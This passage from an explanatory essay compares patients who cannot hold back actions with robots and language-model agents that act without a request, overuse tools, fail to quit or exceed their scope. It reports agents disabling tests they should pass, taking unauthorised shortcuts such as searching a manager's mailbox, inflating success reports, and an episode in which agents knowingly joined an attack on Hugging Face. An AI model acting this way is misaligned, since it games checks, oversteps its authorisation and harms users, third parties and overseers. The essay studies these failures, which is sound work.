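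Some direct evidence also supports a brake. Choo and colleagues mention that electrical stimulation has revealed a direct connection from the right inferior frontal gyrus to the subthalamic nucleus, and that how fast people stop varies partly with the condition of this tract. They add that surprising events make people press less hard and respond more slowly, even when nobody has asked them to stop. Some of this suppression affects the motor system broadly, as one would expect from a general brake but not from competition between two particular actions.

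But a mechanism for stopping movements doesn't explain why people use it at the right time. According to *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, people may differ little in how well they can suppress a movement, and much more in whether they keep the goal active enough to trigger the suppression. If the goal is inactive, they make the habitual response. The trigger failures in Choo's patients fit this proposal, although those patients may have missed the signal for reasons unrelated to their goals.

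*Response inhibition and exercise* (2026) describes a common distinction that allows for both views. In proactive inhibition, a goal prepares a person for the possibility of stopping, while in reactive inhibition, a signal triggers a rapid stop. Each view seems to explain a different part of this process best, and the evidence probably supports a fast stopping mechanism that depends on goals to be useful. This account may still be incomplete, because the automatic suppression that S.A.'s right hand lacked doesn't seem to need a goal or a decision to stop.

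Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022), in *Whither Inhibition?*, go further and argue that inhibition is a result people try to achieve, not a process that achieves it. This is a useful warning about everyday restraint, because a person who leaves the biscuits in the cupboard may never need to cancel a reach for one. But we still need to explain how someone stops a hand that is already moving.

### A working brake without a goal

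Suppose a patient has an intact stopping mechanism but no goal of leaving the examiner's things alone. Both views predict that she will pick up his glass, because doing so conflicts with none of her goals, but they differ on what could interrupt her.

If there is a dedicated brake, a sudden tone should make her hand hesitate, even if the tone means nothing to her. She should then carry on, since she still has no reason to leave the glass alone. She should also do well on the stop-signal task, because the instructions give her the goal and a signal marks when to use the brake. Instructions also supply the goal in the executive tests that relate weakly to utilization behaviour.

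If restraint comes only from active goals, a meaningless tone should interrupt her only by prompting another action, such as turning to look. Her results on the stop-signal task should depend on how well she keeps the instruction active. She might stop at normal speed on most trials but have more trigger failures as the session goes on, especially if signals are rare.

Some of Flanagan's patients behaved a little like this imagined patient. They stopped copying the clinician when asked, but soon started again. But a spoken instruction can provide a goal as well as trigger a brake, so their behaviour doesn't show which of the two views is right. A meaningless tone would be a better test, provided the examiner also recorded where the patient looked.

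People with an anarchic hand, such as G.P., seem to have the opposite problem, in that their goal is clear but can't stop the hand. This challenges the idea that an active goal is enough to stop a prepared action. Defenders of that idea could reply that G.P.'s goal was active but no longer influenced the competition among actions for that hand.

The stop-signal task could help here if patients did it with each hand separately. If an anarchic hand stopped normally at a tone but not when the patient wanted it to, much as M.A.'s hand released its grip only on command, its stopping mechanism would still work, but the patient could not trigger it from their own goals. If the hand failed to stop in both cases, the mechanism itself might be damaged, but researchers would first have to estimate how often the tone had started the stop process.

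## Artificial agents that must stop or hold back

Researchers have to infer from a patient's behaviour whether a brake, a goal or the link between them has failed. Engineers decide whether to include each of these parts in an artificial agent. They can also remove the goal and keep everything else the same, which no examiner can do with a person.

### A full kettle when nobody wants tea

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The simplest kind depends only on the current observation, o, and engineers write it as π(a | o), the probability of each action a given o. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | o, g), also depends on a goal, g, such as having a cup of tea on the table. An agent's ability to hold back also depends on having an explicit option to do nothing, without which it must always choose some action, and a termination condition, which is a rule for when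 to drop a goal.

Suppose a kitchen robot learns by imitating 100 demonstrations that all start with a full kettle. In 90 of them a person makes tea, and in the other 10 the person fills a hot-water bottle. If the kettle is later full when nobody wants either, a policy that depends only on the observation will still make tea about 90% of the time and fill a bottle the rest of the time. It will never leave the kettle alone, because no demonstration showed a person doing that.

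If the training also includes 100 demonstrations of a person leaving the kettle alone, but the kitchen looks the same in all 200, the robot will wait about half the time, whether or not somebody has asked for tea. But if people who want tea always put out an empty cup, the robot can learn to make tea when it sees the cup and to wait when it doesn't. So a policy without a goal can hold back, as long as its training covered the situation and something visible distinguishes that situation from ones where it should act.

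Adding a goal solves some of these problems but not all of them.

| Design | Nobody has asked for tea | Somebody asks, then cancels while the kettle heats |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only, trained only on using the kettle | Makes tea or fills a bottle | Carries on |
| Goal, but no option to do nothing | Has to do something, so probably uses the kettle | Has to do something, so may well carry on |
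| Goal and option to do nothing, but no termination condition | Waits | Finishes the tea and may make more |
| The same, with a rule to stop once the tea is made | Waits | Finishes the tea |
| The same, with a further rule to stop if the person cancels | Waits | Stops |

Even the last robot could cause trouble. If it freezes when the person cancels, the kettle keeps heating, so stopping safely may take one more action. Its design also doesn't limit how it gets the tea, so if asked for tea with milk, it might take the neighbour's milk. It would then be pursuing a goal too far, unlike a robot that makes tea because the kettle is full, which has no goal.

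### Whether an agent needs explicit goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that explicit models of the world get in the way of building simple forms of intelligence. He thought a robot should use the world as its model. His robots consisted of layers that each linked sensing fairly directly to action, with no central store of goals. In the kitchen, the empty cup would replace a goal representation, because the robot could detect from the cup that somebody wants tea and wouldn't have to remember anything.

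This works only if the surroundings show what people want. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a robot can act on sight alone. They trained a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, without showing it the instructions. Across 24 simulated tasks it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that had the instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten different tasks share one simulated kitchen, success fell from 97.4% to 9.8%, about what a robot would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

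Lian and colleagues explain the difference with a bound from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the action a and the instruction ℓ reveal about each other once the view v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given that view. In the first 100 kettle demonstrations this uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and adding the 100 demonstrations of waiting raises it to about 1.23 bits, counting "no request" as an instruction. If every full kettle came with a request for tea, the uncertainty would be zero. The robot could then imitate its demonstrations perfectly while ignoring the instructions, so training would not teach it to use them.

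Other designers give the agent explicit goals and divide the work among several parts. Webb and colleagues did this in their Modular Agentic Planner, which they first described in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) and published in 2025. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), the planner has six modules, each a language model with a role inspired by the prefrontal cortex. Their roles are to break up the task, propose actions, check for errors, predict the next state, evaluate that state, and coordinate the other modules. The planner performed well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and on PlanBench, a set of planning problems.

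These results support using explicit goals to plan several steps ahead, which Brooks's argument about simple intelligence doesn't really address. They are much weaker evidence about restraint. A puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi comes with a goal and ends when the player reaches it, so a planner could do very well on it and still do something foolish with a full kettle that nobody had mentioned. L.E. was similar in one respect, since he could do the examiners' tasks but used their belongings between tasks.

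### Robots that start without an instruction

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the kettle example in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They tested six vision-language-action policies in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, using the same 200 starting arrangements each time and changing only the instruction. They counted a robot as not having started if it touched nothing, completed nothing, and kept its arm within 5 cm of its starting position.

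When the instruction was empty, all six policies started acting in all 200 episodes. Five of them completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth rarely completed a task but nearly always touched the stove first.

The instructed goal still strongly influenced which task the robot carried out, but it did not control whether the robot acted. When Jang and colleagues gave two of the policies an instruction for a different task in the same scene, the policies completed the new task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. When the instruction was impossible, such as eating the cream cheese, the same two policies always started acting anyway, and completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes.

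This behaviour fits the definition of stimulus-driven action quite well, provided the definition includes past learning. The scene alone didn't determine what the policies did, because different policies tended to perform different tasks in the same kitchen, such as putting the bowl on the plate or the wine bottle on the rack.

Earlier results support the same conclusion. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction with "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movement as before. When they removed the bottle the robot was supposed to pick up, it grasped at the place where the bottle usually stood. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that one policy did about as well on a set of object-moving tasks without an instruction as with one.

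Other findings fit less easily with the idea that robots ignore language. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that the internal activity of two models reacted strongly to an empty instruction. Jang and colleagues tested versions of the same two models, and both kept moving. These results are compatible, because an empty instruction can change what a robot does without making it stop. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found that three policies followed the scene, while another family followed the instruction but reached for the place where the requested object had been in training. In that family, the instruction seems to retrieve a learned movement that seeing the object does not correct.

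These robots always start because their training included no examples of waiting. Jang and colleagues point out that each training demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some developers also delete the moments when the robot is still.

They tried three remedies. The first, adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, stopped none of the six policies, and three of them completed more unwanted tasks than before.

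The second was a gate outside the policy. It compared the movement the policy generated for the given instruction with the one it generated for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This worked well for five of the six policies. With the sixth, the arm stayed still on 22% of proper instructions. These failures were concentrated in three tasks, including the one the policy carried out most often when the instruction was empty. The gate also checks only once, at the start, so it wouldn't help if someone changed their mind after the arm began moving.

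The third remedy was to train one policy on examples of holding still, which Jang and colleagues did three times with different random seeds. In 1,800 episodes with empty or meaningless instructions, the retrained policies never completed a task. But they often let the arm drift, and for some inputs one policy kept it within 5 cm in as few as 1% of episodes. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three always started, and they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. They had learned to hold still only for inputs that didn't look like tasks, the only kind the training had covered.

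### Calling tools that add nothing

Language-model agents act on software rather than on objects such as cups and drawers. The model reads a request, chooses actions such as searching files or running a program, and carries them out through tools. *SMART* (2025) defines tool overuse as using external tools for something the model could have done with its own knowledge.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that one small model made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, and a much larger one made 1,482. It describes the default behaviour as "tools are available, therefore use them," which could almost describe Lhermitte's patients. Prompts that discouraged tool use reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones.

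*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple questions, and access to tools lowered one model's score on these questions by about 11%. Models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers used tools considerably more.

These cases should not all be treated as utilization behaviour, though. An agent that uses a calculator for an easy sum is still using it to answer the question, and checking may be sensible if the agent can't predict which sums it will get wrong. L.E. used objects that had nothing to do with his task. To find the same behaviour in an agent, researchers would have to supply tools that couldn't help with the question and see whether the agent used them.

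### Failing to quit

An agent can also carry on with the right task for too long. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable programming tasks and interfered with the environment, for example by making files impossible to edit. Some faults cleared on a retry, so an agent that gave up at the first error would also do badly. The researchers marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know that only outside help would work.

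In tasks that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs collected enough evidence to show it. Agents reached this point after about 7.5 steps on average, out of a budget of 80, but 33.5% of runs still used up the whole budget. Some of these agents tried things they shouldn't have, such as disabling the tests they were supposed to pass. All such attempts that the researchers detected came after the agent had collected this evidence.

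Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, which suggests that many of the agents could use the evidence once they had an acceptable way to stop. But the tool wasn't enough for every agent, as one model hardly ever used it.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, compared telling agents that they could quit a task with telling them when they must. They tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which the user's request left out something important. Permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Instructions on when they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

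Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks with hardly any loss of helpfulness, which is a little suspicious. Bonagiri and colleagues think agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible here, because the scenarios were designed to contain hidden risks and helpfulness was low to begin with. The scores also came from another language model. In ordinary work, an agent that quit this often would probably be much less useful.

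Part of the trouble may be that many agents have no separate termination condition. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 widely used frameworks for building agents and found several in which the model's own output determines whether the agent continues. In one, the agent runs until the model produces a reply without calling a tool. The same policy that tends to keep acting therefore also determines when the agent stops.

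*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that an agent offer evidence that it has finished, and that another program check this evidence before letting it stop. This should reduce false claims of success. But if the task is impossible or the user has cancelled it, the evidence will never be good enough, so the check could make the agent persist even longer unless it has another way to stop.

Recent models also differ in how well they judge whether they have finished. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), models controlled a robot by writing code and had to report whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra ended with a correct report more often than Claude Opus 5, even when it had failed the task.

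### Exceeding the scope of a request

Agents sometimes take unauthorised actions because they help with an assigned task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 tasks in which an agent could either work within its limits or take a tempting shortcut outside them. For example, an agent asked to draft an email might search a manager's mailbox for extra material.

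Models that completed over 90% of the tasks took an unauthorised shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. The model that took shortcuts least often, in 2.9% of runs, completed only 27% of the tasks, so it may have stayed within its limits mainly because it did so little. For 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one run succeeded without any violation, so breaking the limits was usually unnecessary.

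These figures don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers built a temptation into every task. People who checked a sample of 20 tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

*OverAct* (2026) distinguishes what a request literally covers from what the user would want. Somebody who asks a banking agent for their balance might also be glad to hear about an unpaid bill. A strict benchmark would count mentioning the bill as exceeding the request, even though the user wouldn't mind.

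Agents can be much more likely to stay within their limits when those limits are stated. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless requests, with or without a statement of what they were authorised to touch. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agents could evidently hold back, but they didn't reliably work out where to do so without being told.

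In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. They wrote 90 tasks that were unsafe, ambiguous or impossible, such as cropping a picture to a negative size. Across nine models, agents set out to perform the unwanted action in 80.8% of tasks on average and completed it in 41.3%. The researchers noticed that the agents' reasoning often covered how to carry out a request but not whether to do so.

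### Reacting to tools or pursuing a goal too far

Most of these agents had a goal, and what they did wrong served it. They were quite unlike C.U., who had just eaten but peeled an apple because it was there. It seems more natural to say the agents pursued a goal too far.

In the clearest example, from July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated program would score their work. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

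This is hard to explain as a reaction to whatever tools were available, because the agents worked towards a distant result for days and changed their methods along the way. It is less clear which goal they were pursuing. Some gathered information for the others even though this risked failing their own tasks, so the goal of getting a good score for themselves doesn't explain everything they did.

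The agents that knew they were out of scope resemble the man who said he was not supposed to cut the string while he cut it. In goal neglect, an instruction has too little influence on behaviour, and the same could be true of the limits on these agents. But the resemblance may be superficial, because the agents had a strong competing goal, while the man had no obvious purpose in cutting.

The evidence about the agents' motives rests partly on their written reasoning, which may not accurately describe what caused their behaviour. The evidence about the patients' motives has the same weakness. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

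The two explanations can be difficult to separate, as in Cao and colleagues' benchmark, where each permitted step returned extra information that made an unauthorised next step seem natural. The surroundings prompted the shortcut, which also helped with the task, so either influence alone might have been enough to cause the shortcut.

Researchers can test agents by giving them tools but no task. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed ten language models in simulated public-service offices with records to read and pending decisions. Some prompts left the agent free to do what it wanted, and in one the agent was told it had no assigned task. Nothing in the office changed unless the agent changed it.

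The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but wrote something or gave themselves a task in only 18.7%. When they had an explicit task, 86.0% produced something. Unlike the robots, most of these agents did not do whatever work their surroundings made possible.

In 80.3% of the runs without a task, the agent wrote nothing and carried on until it reached the limit on turns or time, often rereading files. Only 2.7% read at least five records and then chose to finish. Carrying on in this way resembles L.E.'s toying only loosely, because the prompts invited the agents to look around.

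The models also varied widely, from one that produced something in 90.0% of the runs without a task to one that never did. Most were small or fairly old by late 2026, so the results may not apply to the agents that overstep most. Kozachek and Srivastava later asked agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the waiting decisions in 87% of runs. A vague invitation may be enough of a goal for a more capable model.

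### Withdrawing the goal and leaving the tools

In the studies by Jang's team and by Kozachek and Srivastava, the agents had no goal from the start. A better test would give the agent a goal, let it begin, and then remove the goal while leaving the tools in place. A second condition would remove the tools and leave the goal.

| Change partway through | If the tools drive the action | If the goal drives the action |
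|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the goal, leave the tools | The agent carries on | The agent stops |
| Keep the goal, remove the tool in use | The agent stops or turns to an unrelated tool | The agent looks for another way to reach the goal |

In the kitchen, the person would say "I don't want tea any more" once the robot had picked up the kettle. The message shouldn't be "stop", because the robot might have a brake that responds to that word, and obeying it wouldn't show whether the goal controlled the action. Comparing the robot's responses to the two messages would also show whether it can stop on command but not when the person no longer wants tea.

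The old request usually stays in the text that a language-model agent reads. If the agent carries on, that request may be driving it rather than the tools. The experimenter could check this by giving the half-finished work to a fresh copy of the agent that has never seen the request. If the fresh copy also finishes the work, the tools and files are enough to prompt it.

Even then, the fresh copy might have a goal. Developers train these models to be helpful, so an agent that finds a half-written report may conclude that somebody wants it finished. The experimenter could test this by leaving a note saying that nobody will use the report. An agent that was trying to be helpful should then leave the report unfinished, much as an animal stops working for a reward it no longer wants. An agent that finishes the report anyway is harder to describe as serving a goal, unless its goal is to finish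 things.

The agent must also have an explicit option to do nothing. Otherwise, if it carries on, that might show only that its designers gave it no alternative. The testing should take place in a simulation, since an agent that fails could do real damage.

### What the comparison with patients can support

Some of the following advice for designers rests on experiments with artificial agents. Training should include examples of waiting in scenes where the agent could act, and an agent that may meet an impossible task should have a way to hand the task over. Designers should also state an agent's limits, because the agent may not infer them.

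Other suggestions come only from analogy with the patients, whose cases don't show that an agent will fail in the same way. L.E. used objects most between tasks, so it may be worth watching what an agent does between tasks too. C.U. did well on frontal tests, so a high score on assigned tasks may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it has no task. M.A. could let go when the examiner ordered him to but not when he wanted to, so an agent that obeys a stop button might still fail to stop when its own evidence gives it reason to.

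The analogy is weakest on causes. Patients with utilization behaviour had left other people's glasses alone for decades before their injury, whereas Jang's robots were never shown an example of leaving anything alone, so they hadn't lost an ability to hold back. To imitate the patients more closely, researchers could train a robot to wait, damage the part of it that represents the goal, and check whether the robot still handled the kettle skilfully when it should have left it on the counter.
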